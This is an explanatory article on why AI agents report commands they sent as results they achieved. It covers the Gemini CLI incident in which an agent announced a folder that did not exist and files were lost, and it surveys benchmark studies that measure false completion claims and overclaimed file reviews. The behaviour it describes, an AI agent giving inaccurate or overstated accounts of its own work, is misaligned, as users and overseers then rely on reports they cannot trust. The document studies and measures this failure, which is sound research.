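# Why AI agents report an action they issued as a result they achieved

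## What is the difference between issuing an action and achieving its effect?

An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text, connected to software that runs some of that text as commands. Agents can create files, query databases, send messages and change bookings, and they usually finish a job by telling the user briefly what they did. Sometimes that account is wrong because the agent reports a command's intended result as achieved when it can show only that it sent the command. Researchers call this error false success, overclaiming or illusory completion. It harms people who rely on the account. For example, a customer who reads that a refund has gone through stops chasing it.

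### The Gemini CLI file loss

A well-known example comes from July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, which runs commands on the user's own computer. He is not a developer. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which excerpts a Mashable report, quotes him calling himself a "curious product manager" experimenting with vibe coding, which means programming by telling an AI system in ordinary language what to build. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, dates the event to 21 July in its entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*.

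Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent correctly answered that it could not rename a folder while inside it, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. It sent mkdir, the command that creates a folder. According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the command failed and did not create the folder. The agent still sent the commands to move the files. The news site LatestLY reported that the agent told Gupta it had created the folder and moved all the files there.

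Gupta checked his desktop, the file manager and the path, but found no such folder, and the old one was empty. When he asked the agent to put the files back, it tried to fetch them from the folder that did not exist. The agent began its last message with "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" and said that the mkdir command had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the later move commands as successful.

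Gupta attributed the loss to the Windows move command, which renames a file to the destination's name when the destination does not exist. Each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only one remained. He also wrote that the agent never did a "read-after-write" check to see whether mkdir had worked.

The mechanism is less certain than the headlines suggest. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool works and had produced the analysis with AI's help, according to a passage quoted by a reader in a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage. Other readers disputed the details. One said that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file name and stops with an error. Another said that the overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, but the command output showed none. A third wondered whether the agent's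 sandbox, which restricts it to one project folder, had blocked the mkdir command. Google did not answer Mashable's request for comment.

The agent's confession cannot establish how the files disappeared, so that question remains open. As another commenter in the thread argued, a model that has to explain an earlier run produces a plausible reading of the record, and the confession is itself qualified with "likely". The evidence that the agent announced a folder the user could not find comes from Gupta's account and the session log he posted to GitHub, and it does not depend on how the files were destroyed.

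### What an agent can see of its own actions

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, typically the name of a function and the values to give it. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the outcome, as text, to what the model reads before it writes its next call or message. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including the messages, the tool calls and whatever the tools returned. The final report is the last message to the user, and a completion claim is any statement in that report that an action or task is complete.

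An agent can claim completion by filling in a status field as well as by writing a sentence. In the AppWorld benchmark, agents operate simulated email, payment and shopping apps and end each run by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that two of the four agent designs in the published AppWorld runs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome, so their entries can't be used to tell which tasks succeeded.

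The agent can see only the text that its tools return. In many command shells, mkdir prints nothing when it successfully creates a folder, so a failure whose error message gets lost on the way back looks the same as success. A commenter in the thread on frontpage described coding tools that failed to tell the model whether a terminal command had failed, and others that cut the output so short that it was useless.

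### One refund in five stages

Advani's leading example is an airline agent that tells a customer about an updated reservation and a "refund of $686 processed to your card". The airline's database has no record of it. Five stages lie between wanting to pay such a refund and the money arriving in the passenger's account.

At first, the refund is only planned. The agent has read the request, looked up the fare rules and written in its working notes that it will refund $686. Nothing outside those notes has changed. The agent issues the refund when it sends the tool call to the payment system, and the refund counts as issued whether or not the call succeeds.

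Next the payment system replies that it has received the request, perhaps with a reference number. How much this acknowledgement proves depends on the system. Some systems write the change first and send back the new record, which is close to proof. Others put the request in a queue and reply at once, before making the change.

The fourth stage is the intended effect, the change the action was meant to bring about. To check for it, the agent needs a postcondition, a statement that is true exactly when the effect is in place. For this refund, the postcondition might be "the payment record for this booking shows a refund of $686 to the card that paid for it". The agent checks the postcondition with a confirming read. In this case, it fetches the payment record after the call and looks for the refund.

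The user's goal comes last. A correct record does not guarantee that the passenger has the money, because the card may have expired or the bank may take a week. The passenger may also have wanted a seat on another flight, but misunderstood and accepted the refund. The agent can rarely see any of this itself.

Each stage supports a different sentence.

| Stage | What the agent must have seen | What it may then write |
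|---|---|---|
| Planned | Its own plan | "I intend to request a refund of $686." |
| Issued | Its own tool call | "I have sent a request for a refund of $686." |
| Acknowledged | The reply to that call | "The payment system has received the request. I have not yet seen the refund on your booking." |
| Effect in place | The payment record, read after the call | "Your booking now shows a refund of $686 to the card you paid with." |
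| Goal met | Word from the passenger | "You have told me that the money arrived." |

The airline agent wrote a sentence from the fourth row even though the database contained no refund. According to Gupta, Gemini CLI also wrote a fourth-row sentence about its folder when it had only reached the second row.

The stages do not always happen in order. If the payment system pays the refund but its reply gets lost on the network, the effect is in place without an acknowledgement. An agent that then reports a failure makes the opposite mistake, denying a result it achieved, and one that tries again may pay the passenger twice. Checking the payment record first guards against both mistakes.

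Where the fourth stage ends and the fifth begins also depends on who is measuring. The airline example comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, which scores a run 1 if the final state matches the task's specification and 0 otherwise. A correct database is therefore enough for the benchmark, but not for a passenger who is still waiting on a bank.

### Two precedents

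Engineers dealt with the gap between a signal and its effect long before language models. *HTTP Semantics* (2022), the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for web requests, has a separate reply for the third stage. Status code 202, "Accepted", means that the server has accepted a request but has not finished processing it, and may never carry it out. The standard describes this reply as "intentionally noncommittal". HTTP has no way of sending a second status code later for the same request, so a client has to send another request to learn the outcome. Code 201, "Created", means that the new resource exists. A program that treats a 202 as a 201 makes the same mistake as the airline agent.

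The other precedent is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to let pressure out of the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open when it should have closed. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the presidential commission under John Kemeny, describes how a light on the control panel misled the operators. The light showed that the electric power which opened the valve had gone off, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut. The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes while cooling water drained out. A high temperature in the pipe below the valve was an indirect sign of this, but the operators attributed it to a leak they already knew about.

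The indicator showed the signal correctly, but people wrongly inferred the valve's position from it. An AI agent both sends the command and reports the result, so the user may never see that the result was inferred.

### False claims and unverified claims

A completion claim is false if the actual state contradicts it, and unverified if the agent makes it without reading the state to confirm it. A claim is often both, but it can be one without the other.

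Suppose an agent handles the same kind of refund on two days. Each time, it sends the request, receives an acknowledgement and writes "your refund has been processed" without checking the payment record. The payment system issues the refund on Monday but drops the request from its queue on Tuesday. The agent verified neither claim, and only Monday's was true. A test that scores only the final state will give the agent full marks for Monday, even though it didn't check the result.

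Advani looked for false success only among failed runs, reasoning that a successful run has by definition done the task, and found 616 cases in 1,730 failures on tau2-bench. That count excludes claims like Monday's, which occur in successful runs, so it cannot show how often agents report success without checking the result.

An agent can also read a record to confirm its action worked and still be wrong, because it opened the wrong booking or the database returned an old copy of the record.

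In an honest failure, the agent does not complete the task and says so. Advani's examples include "I'm unable to apply that override", and the category also covers agents that transfer the customer to a human or stop to ask whether to proceed. The database may look the same as after a false success, but the customer knows that the problem is unresolved.

Cao and colleagues, whose work Advani discusses, describe a different problem, which they call "corrupt success". The agent reaches the right final state but breaks a rule on the way, for instance by skipping a required policy check. Its claim to have completed the task can still be true.

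None of these definitions depends on intent. Readers of Gupta's story argued over whether a language model can lie, but that question doesn't need to be settled here, because a claim is false if the folder is not there.

### Three faults behind the same sentence

"Your files are in the new folder" can be false because the agent never sent the command, or because the command did nothing or did something else. The user can't tell from the sentence which of these happened.

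An agent that claims a result without having sent the command is reporting something it only planned to do. Advani describes AppWorld runs in which agents read the state of the apps, changed nothing and then claimed completion. This fault is comparatively easy to establish from the trajectory alone. AppWorld's tools distinguish GET calls, which fetch information, from calls such as POST that can change something. If a run contains only GET calls, apart from the closing call in which the agent files its status, it cannot have sent a payment, and there is no need to inspect the payment app.

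The central case is an action that the agent issued but that had no effect. It is harder to spot because the right command appears at the right place in the trajectory. Gemini CLI's mkdir was such a case, according to Gupta. Someone who reads only the list of commands will find nothing wrong, because the evidence is in the reply to the command, if that reply is informative, or in the state of the disk.

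The remaining fault is an action that takes effect but is the wrong one. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, gives the example of an agent that orders the replacement of lines 40 to 52 in a file after its contents have shifted by one line. The edit overwrites the wrong lines, no error appears, and the agent reports success. Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 Python files, fixing the correct result of each edit in advance and then changing the files slightly before applying it, as might happen between an agent's reading a file and writing to it. When edits were addressed by line number, a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Under strict matching, edits that quote the code they are meant to replace never changed the wrong place unnoticed, because an edit that cannot find its quotation fails with an error. Many did fail, however, and when the quotation had to match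 exactly, only 17.6% of the edits to changed files succeeded. These trials tested only the editing step, so they don't measure how often agents use outdated line numbers.

Althoubi sorts outcomes into success, "clean failure" and "silent failure". An action that does not take effect counts as a clean failure, on the assumption that the agent is told and can try again. But if Gupta's account is right, the mkdir command he describes had no effect and the agent carried on as if it had. Whether a failure is clean therefore depends on whether the agent receives the error message and how it responds.

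His session may also contain two of the faults in a row. If his analysis holds, the mkdir did nothing, and the move commands that followed renamed the files in a way that destroyed them. The two commands need different postconditions. Checking that the folder existed would have been enough for the mkdir, but the moves require checking that every file is now in the new folder. A check only that the files had left the old folder would have passed even though they were destroyed.

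## How often do agents report effects that are not there?

Published rates of false completion claims range from 3% to 76%. Agents differ, but researchers also define false claims differently and divide by different totals, so a rate means little without its definition and denominator.

### Failed runs that end with a confident message

Advani counted false successes in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The graded runs came from a public leaderboard hosted by the company Sierra and covered eight models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents completed the task in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

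Advani then sorted the failed runs by whether their last message matched two lists of phrases. The first list has phrases that suggest a completion claim, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The second has phrases that suggest an admission or a handover, such as "I cannot", "shall I proceed" and "transferring you to a human agent". A run counts as a false success if its last message matches only the first list, an honest failure if it matches only the second, and ambiguous if it matches both or neither. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs.

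False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. In retail they outnumbered honest failures, which made up 28%. These figures come from the paper's data table. Its text gives two different ranges for airline and retail, 45–48% and 44–52%. The table's figures are consistent with the total number of false successes. Excluding the 15 in telecom leaves 601, which is 47% of the 1,288 airline and retail failures.

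The share of failures that were false successes varied widely by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2, 30–35% for the two Anthropic models, 40–50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

It is unclear how many of the 616 runs contain the error studied here, a report of an effect that is not in place. Advani defines a false success as a claim to have completed an action that, according to the tool calls and the score, did not occur. But the sorting rule does not use the tool calls. It checks only whether the task failed and the agent used confident words, and both can be true of a run in which the announced action did happen.

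A run can count as a false success even when the agent's report is true. Suppose a customer asks for a later flight and an extra bag, and the agent changes the flight, forgets the bag and writes "your reservation has been updated". The task scores 0 because the bag is missing. The customer may still be misled about the bag, but the agent has not reported an effect that didn't happen. A run also counts as a false success if the agent pays a refund that the airline's rules forbid and truthfully reports it.

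The count of 616 therefore includes an unknown number of runs where the reported effect was not absent. It also misses some false claims, because the rule checks only the last message and not earlier ones, where an agent might have falsely said "I have cancelled your order." Some of the 361 ambiguous runs may contain false claims too. If all of them did, the share of failures would rise from 36% to 56%.

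To check the labels, Advani had a human read 200 failed runs in full, 100 from each of the two main groups, and classify how the agent closed the conversation. The human agreed with 92 of the 100 false-success labels and 91 of the 100 honest-failure labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. This is good evidence that the phrase lists detect a confident ending, but it doesn't establish that the announced effect was missing, which the human was not asked to judge.

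A direct measurement would check the final database for the effect of each action the agent announced in its last message. The benchmark's records should make this possible, but Advani reports no such count. The 616 cases are best read as failed tasks that the agent presented as resolved.

### Why false success was rare in telecom

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom tasks, which involve troubleshooting a device, the simulated customer can also inspect and change the state. Advani calls this dual control.

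Dual control could suppress false success. When the agent says it has fixed the fault, the customer can look at the device and reply that it still doesn't work. That reply gives the agent the result of a confirming read it didn't make, and the agent can then try again or admit that it is stuck. Telecom agents did fail less often, in 11% of runs against 22% in the other two domains, and 79% of their failures were honest.

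Advani is right to present this as a hypothesis, because the data include only one dual-control domain, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in more than who can see the state. Repairing a device is a different kind of task from refunding a ticket. Telecom agents may also hand difficult cases to a human more often for reasons unrelated to the customer's view of the device, and a handover counts as an honest failure.

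The phrase lists may also contribute to the gap between telecom and the other domains. Several of the claim phrases concern refunds, orders and bookings, so a message like "your connection is working again" matches none of them, and a run that ended with it would be classed as ambiguous. But the ambiguous group is about the same size in telecom (18% of failures) as in airline (17%), and smaller than in retail (24%). Even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the telecom share of false successes would be 21%, less than half the share in the other domains. The lists are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

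To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same telecom tasks twice, once with a customer who can inspect the device and once with a customer who can't.

### How far can a user trust a completion claim?

The 616 false successes are 36% of the failed runs and 6% of all runs. An airline that wants to know how many customers will leave with a wrong idea of their booking needs the share of all runs. The share of failed runs describes how an agent behaves once it has failed, and it can rise even as the agent improves. For example, an agent might fail 200 times in 1,000 runs and claim success in 80 of those failures. If its successor fails 50 times in as many runs and claims success in 30 of those failures, the share of failures reported as successes rises from 40% to 60%, but the number of misled customers falls from 80 to 30.

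A customer who reads "your refund has been processed" needs a third figure, the share of completion claims that are false. Advani classified only the failed runs, so the number of true claims is unknown. If every successful run also ended with a completion claim, 616 of 8,762 claims, or 7%, would be false. If some successful runs ended without one, the share would be higher.

The highest published rate, 75.8%, also comes from Advani, and it has the narrowest denominator. It describes AppWorld, where unit tests check the state of the apps. Advani included only the two agent designs that sometimes filed "fail" as their closing status, and counted only failed runs in which the agent filed a status. The agents filed "success" in 1,425 of those 1,879 runs. The two designs filed "success" 2,014 times in all, so 71% of their success claims were false. They falsely claimed success in 41% of their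 3,510 total runs.

The AppWorld label has an advantage over the phrase lists because the status refers to the whole task, so a failed test directly contradicts it. But the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are about two years old or more, so the result gives no estimate for current agents.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) measured the share of claims directly for newer models. Its agents act as patient advocates, who deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers to get patients the care a clinician has recommended. The benchmark has 47 simulated cases, each modelled on a real one. Fourteen models worked on each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. A program tracks the state of the simulated world and decides whether the agent reached every required outcome. The agents did so in 921 runs and fell short in 1,053.

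Each run ends with a summary. Reviewers who saw neither the model nor the grade judged whether each summary clearly claimed completion. They found 717 that did, and 233 of these (32%) came from runs that had missed required outcomes. Those 233 runs were 22% of the incomplete runs and 12% of all runs. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately on what counted as a clear claim (kappa 0.48), and other reviewers settled their disagreements. The count excludes a further 34% of summaries, which reported a mix of finished and unfinished work.

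Many agents also claimed less than they had achieved. The agent clearly claimed that the case was complete in only 484 of the 921 runs that reached every outcome.

The 233 claims are not all reports of absent effects either. In one case, a patient needs a new walker, and the agent must confirm that it has arrived by checking the delivery status or asking the patient. An agent that arranges the delivery and closes the case without doing either has missed a required outcome, but its unverified claim may still be true, since the walker may have arrived. In 330 of the 1,053 incomplete runs, the agent lacked only information of this sort (facts, documents or statuses). Vasudevan and colleagues do not report how many of the 233 claims came from those runs.

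When Claude Opus 5 claimed completion, it was right 88% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 30% of the time. Most of this gap reflects how often the two models finish the job rather than a difference in honesty. If each model had claimed completion after every run without checking, Opus 5 would have been right 81.6% of the time and Haiku 4.5 13.5%, because those are the shares of runs in which they reached every outcome. Both models did better than that, so their claims carry some information, but Opus 5 did only modestly better.

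### Claims without feedback and claims without work

All these agents could read replies from their tools or from the people they dealt with. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removes those replies. Its test, VIGIL, puts a model in control of a simulated household robot. The model receives one picture per step from the robot's viewpoint and no signal that an action has worked. If it tries to open a refrigerator, it has to tell from the next picture whether the door is open. To end the episode, it must file a report, such as "success" or "fail", which a program compares with the hidden state of the house.

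The main analysis covers ten models, with 1,000 episodes each. The number of false reports of success ranged from 49 for InternVL3.5-38B to 650 for Claude Sonnet 4. Across the ten models there were 2,574, which is 26% of all episodes and about 42% of the 6,195 episodes in which the robot had not reached its goal. (The paper's "false report" rate is higher for some models because it also covers other kinds of wrong report.)

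Gemini 3.1 Pro falsely reported success fewer times than GPT-5.4 (225 against 302), but it did so in a larger share of its failed episodes. It failed in 423 episodes and reported success in 53% of them, while GPT-5.4 failed in 708 and reported success in 43%.

A low count of false reports can also hide a failure to report success. InternVL3.5-38B made few false reports because it seldom reported at all. It reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of those it continued until it ran out of steps without reporting success. A robot that behaves this way rarely misleads its user, but it often fails to tell them when a task is done, such as turning on a lamp.

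Chen and colleagues scored how far each robot had got when it reported success. Depending on the model, in 65–88% of the false reports the robot had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed any object that mattered to the task. Near misses, such as a door that had almost opened, were less common. The researchers suggest that the model may misjudge the scene or may report success simply to end the episode, but they cannot tell which from their data.

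The researchers also tested whether it helped to tell the models when something blocked the robot's path or an object was out of reach. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports of all kinds fell by 23 percentage points, but its rate of correctly reported successes rose by less than one point, and more of its episodes ended with no report. Qwen3.6-27B's rate of false reports rose by four points. This feedback did not indicate whether the goal had been reached, so the experiment does not show what effect such confirmation would have.

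A coding agent that reviews files has no such excuse, because its trajectory shows which files it has opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files, with tasks such as auditing a billing service for security flaws or checking mathematical proofs. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full. The prompts also asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review.

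The researchers then checked the tool calls, counting a file as touched if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs. Another language model, given the list of touched and untouched files, sorted the final reports. In 409 of the 774 incomplete reviews (53%), the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything. It did not mention the gap in another 213, and disclosed it in only 152.

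For some models, the rate of false claims depends heavily on whether silence about a gap counts as one. Grok 4.6 explicitly overclaimed in 10% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but its rate rises to 76% if silence is included. Claude Opus 5 explicitly overclaimed in 59% and was never silent about a gap, so its rate is the same either way. Only explicit claims count as false completion claims here, but a user is also likely to think a review was complete if it doesn't mention the unread files.

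Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed more of the defects the researchers had planted in the files: 58%, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Requiring six of the models to hand parts of the work to helper agents raised the number of complete reviews, but it did not make the agents more candid about the reviews that were still incomplete. They failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of those reviews, depending on the model.

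These rates measure how often agents claim to have opened a file when no tool call opened it, not how often they report effects that are not there, such as a new database record or a moved file. Smyth and colleagues also deliberately designed the tasks to make a thorough review difficult, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to agent work in general.

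### Which figures can be compared

The table shows each count as a percentage of each of the three denominators. Several of these percentages were calculated from the published counts and do not appear in the papers.

| Setting | Models | What the claim is checked against | False claims | Share of all runs | Share of failed or incomplete runs | Share of completion claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
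| Customer service (tau2-bench) | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Final state, compared with the task's specification | 616 | 6% | 36% | At least 7% |
| Personal apps (AppWorld) | About 2024 | Unit tests on the state of the apps | 1,425 | 41% | 76%, counting only failures with a filed status | 71% |
| Patient advocacy (BABA-Bench) | Late 2025 to August 2026 | Required outcomes in the simulated world | 233 | 12% | 22% | 32% |
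| Household robot (VIGIL) | 2025 to early 2026 | Hidden state of the simulated house | 2,574 | 26% | About 42% | About 55% |
| File review (OverclaimBench) | Mostly mid-2026 | The agent's own tool calls | 409 | 36% | 53% | At least 53% |

Models within a row can be compared if the comparison accounts for how often each one fails. Comparisons between rows are much weaker. The customer-service and patient-advocacy rows are the most similar, since in both the agent deals with people and organisations and a program grades the outcome. But the patient-advocacy tasks are harder. Agents completed 47% of those runs, compared with 82% of the customer-service runs, and more failures mean more opportunities for a false claim. The method for identifying claims also differs, since one setting uses phrase lists and the other uses reviewers who set aside every mixed summary.

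The AppWorld and tau2-bench rows differ in the models, the tasks, the form of the claim and the rule for which failures to include. Advani declines to compare their rates directly for this reason, and the drop from 76% in the AppWorld row to 36% in the tau2-bench row is not evidence that agents became more honest between 2024 and 2026. The robot row differs from the others because its agents had no replies to read, and the file-review row differs because it concerns work that the agents skipped.

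Claude Opus 5 appears in both the patient-advocacy and the file-review tests, which gives a rough idea of how much the setting matters. As a patient advocate, it was wrong in 12% of its completion claims. As a file reviewer, it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of 100 runs and touched every file in 39. Even if it claimed completeness in all 39 of those runs, 48% of its completeness claims were false. The software around the model also differed, so the task alone does not explain the gap. Still, a company that had tested Opus 5 only as a patient advocate would have badly underestimated how often it overclaims in file reviews.

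## At which steps does the report part from the facts?

Most of the tests above compare an agent's claim with the state of the world at the end of the run. This shows whether the claim was false, but not where the error occurred. Finding that requires reading the trajectory and separating the step where the work went wrong from the step where the agent reported that it had gone right. Annotators for *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark built from agents' trajectories, label the two separately. In an example from their guide, an agent with read-only access makes one mistake by calling an editing tool, which returns a permission error, and a second by telling the user that it has changed the title.

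### Claims that users challenged and agents withdrew

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, traced false reports back through logs of real programming sessions, which developers had agreed to publish in the SWE-chat collection. The researchers started from 1,221 passages that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. Tang, Chen and colleagues had found 16,118 episodes, across 20,574 sessions, in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 23% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work.

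Yang and colleagues kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. An agent's admission proves little, as the Gemini CLI confession showed, so they used admissions only to select cases, then checked each claim against the session's records. They could not settle 56 claims from the records. Two of the researchers independently sorted the other 339, with good agreement (an average kappa of 0.76).

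| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reports "Done", but the change has not reached the pull request |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent counts 14 to-do items where there are ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent names a cause for silent audio that its tests had not isolated |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent credits a fix to a pull request that merged before the fix existed |

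In 110 of the 235 claims that overstated success, the agent reported complete or correct work when a required part was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour that failed under a condition the promise covered, and in 56 it treated an edit, an operation or a partial check as proof of some further result. A claim could belong to more than one category.

The 69.3% does not measure how often agents mistake an action for its effect. That mistake occurs in all three groups of overstated success and among the misattributed evidence, while some overstated claims are oversights, such as missing one of several forms that needed the same change. The selection of reports would also inflate the largest category, because users probably notice a feature that still fails more readily than a wrong explanation of the failure. In a separate random sample of 435 reports, Yang and colleagues found at least one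 false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%), but they do not break that figure down by category.

### Finished work in the wrong place

One user had an open pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a software project, that conflicted with the project's current code. The agent merged the changes locally, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch to the server and reported "Done". But the pull request was linked to a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project. The agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request had not changed.

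Nothing in the agent's work had failed up to that point. The push succeeded, and the tests gave a correct result for the local code, but they could not show where the code went afterwards. When the user pointed out that the conflicts were still there, the agent pushed again, using the branch name that the pull request expected. The pull request still did not change, and the agent then discovered that it had been using the wrong repository. It pushed to the fork and checked that the pull request now pointed to the merged commit, a check it had not made before writing "Done".

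An agent's work can also arrive too late to take effect. In another of the study's cases, an agent pushed a fix to the branch behind a pull request and reported that the fix was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the fix was on the branch but missing from the merged code.

### Real edits with no effect

A user wanted a search page to show every finding rated high or critical. The service behind the page returned 100 results by default, so the agent raised the default to 20,000 and told the user to refresh and search again to see every finding. But the page requested 100 results in every search, which overrode the default, so it would still have received only 100.

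Telling the agent to check its work might not have caught this error, because the agent could have reopened the file and found the new limit where it had put it. It needed to check whether the change had taken effect on the search page, either by running a search through that page or by reading the code that sends the request.

Another agent in the collection was repairing a database that had missing-table errors. It added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The routine split its instructions into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment. Every chunk began with one, so it ran none of them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

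A passing test can mislead when it leaves out the part that fails. An agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode and tested whether it would start. The test used a stand-in for OpenCode and finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then told the user that the plugin "should start normally", without hanging. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. The word "should" expressed some doubt, but the user could not tell from the message that the test had not used the real OpenCode.

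Users outside SWE-chat describe similar failures. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for descriptions of agents that had let their users down. One user found that an agent had defined a function but never called it, and had left one of 15 files unchanged, while reporting otherwise. Of the 6,623 failures the search found, 679 (10%) were misreports of what the agent had done. That percentage covers only failures people chose to post about. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures these users had met most often were not the ones reported most often on Reddit.

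### Plans reported as acts

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which compares agents' claims with their session logs, includes cases where the log contains no action that could have produced the reported result. One agent reported "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." According to its log, it had read some files, written three and run two commands, one that summarises changes and one that displays the state of the local copy. Neither command sends anything to a server. Another agent reported "All tests pass" after twelve actions in which it searched the text of the test files but ran no tests.

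Checking the state of the local copy is a common last step before a push, so the first agent may have reported a push it had not made because that was the next step in a familiar sequence. If the log records every command, it can show that the agent sent no push, but it cannot confirm this explanation.

Sometimes the agent only prepares to make a change but reports the change as made. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent listed seven places where it said it had added a tooltip, a short explanation that appears when the user points at something. For one button, it had added only the line that makes the tooltip code available to that part of the program, and had never attached the tooltip.

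Only 13 of the 339 claims in the collection (4%) were wrong about whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. Agents may make such claims more often than users catch them, but in the cases users caught, the agent had usually acted and then overstated what the action had achieved.

### Steps handed to another system

Much of an agent's work ends with a request to another system. For example, pushing to a repository may start an automatic process that builds and deploys the software. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection pushed a fix this way and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". There was a healthy result, but it was for an older commit. Later checks found that the old version was still running and the new build had not started.

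A handoff makes this error more likely for several reasons. The first reply often only acknowledges the request, and the effect may come after the agent has written its final message. The agent may have no tool to read the system that holds the evidence. Even if it does, a general status check may describe the previous version, as it did here. And once the agent has passed the work on, it has no steps left to take, which is easy to confuse with the task being finished.

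In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) ran an experiment relevant to the last of these reasons. They wrote 12 scenarios about scheduling and customer support, each with two actions, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. They scripted each conversation up to a chosen moment, including the assistant's earlier messages, and then had a model write the next message. The instructions required the model to end its message with a tag showing whether the task needed more information, was ready for action, was partly done or was completed. A program worked out the correct tag from the scripted state before reading the model's answer.

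For the handoff test, the researchers stopped the script after the first action had succeeded but before the second had happened, so the correct tag was always "partly done". In one version, the assistant still had the tool for the second action and was responsible for using it. In the other, they removed the tool and added a data field saying that another system would handle the pending step. Across nine deployments (models together with the settings they run under), the share of responses that falsely reported completion rose from 6.2% in the first version to 64.4% in the second. The share rose in every deployment, by 9 to 88 percentage points.

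Part of this rise occurred because the models included a tag more often, in 76% of responses instead of 31%. They also chose "completed" for a larger share of those tags, 85% after the handoff compared with about a fifth when the assistant still had the second action to perform.

These answers do not show that the models believed the participants had been notified. Wang and colleagues point out that "completed" may have meant that this assistant had nothing left to do. The available tags may have encouraged that reading. The instructions defined "completed" as "the task is finished", which was false, but the tag for a partly finished task contained the word "continue", and the assistant no longer had a tool to continue with. No tag meant "my part is done and another system has the rest". Still, a reader who relied on the definition would conclude that the participants had been notified. A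 false tag could also stop the work, because in 13 of the 17 agent frameworks that the researchers surveyed, something in the model's output normally determines when a run ends.

Because the test changed two things at once, the 64.4% cannot be attributed to either alone. In a follow-up with eight deployments, removing the tool and reassigning the responsibility separately each raised false completion. Removing the tool also produced more correct tags, because models that could not act wrote a report more often. In another test, six deployments that had wrongly reported completion were asked the same question again and answered "completed" in all 820 repetitions.

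Handoffs do not always have this effect. Wang and colleagues also asked for stage tags in telecom tasks from tau2-bench, where the right final action is sometimes to transfer the customer to a human, and the benchmark then counts the task as complete. GPT-6 Astra gave the "completed" tag in none of 18 such checks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8 of 20. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer's problem had been solved, which is a reasonable reading. The nine deployments planned for the scripted tests included neither of these models, so the 64.4% may not apply to the newest models.

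Premature claims were less common in these tests when there was no handoff. Five deployments were least accurate at naming the current stage in the middle of the telecom tasks. Of their errors there, 82–90% put the task at an earlier stage than it had reached, and only 10–18% were premature claims of completion.

### Conspicuous and subtle failures

Agents may report a failure more honestly when it is hard to miss. One person working alone found limited evidence of this with agents that operate a web browser. Two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, each attempted four tasks 20 times per task, including logging in to a website and deleting items until one remained. After each run, a program checked the page against a condition the agent had never seen. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent failed but claimed success. The agent did not report that it had failed in any run.

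The author then ended the session halfway through the login task, which brought the login page back. Mistral Small reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs.

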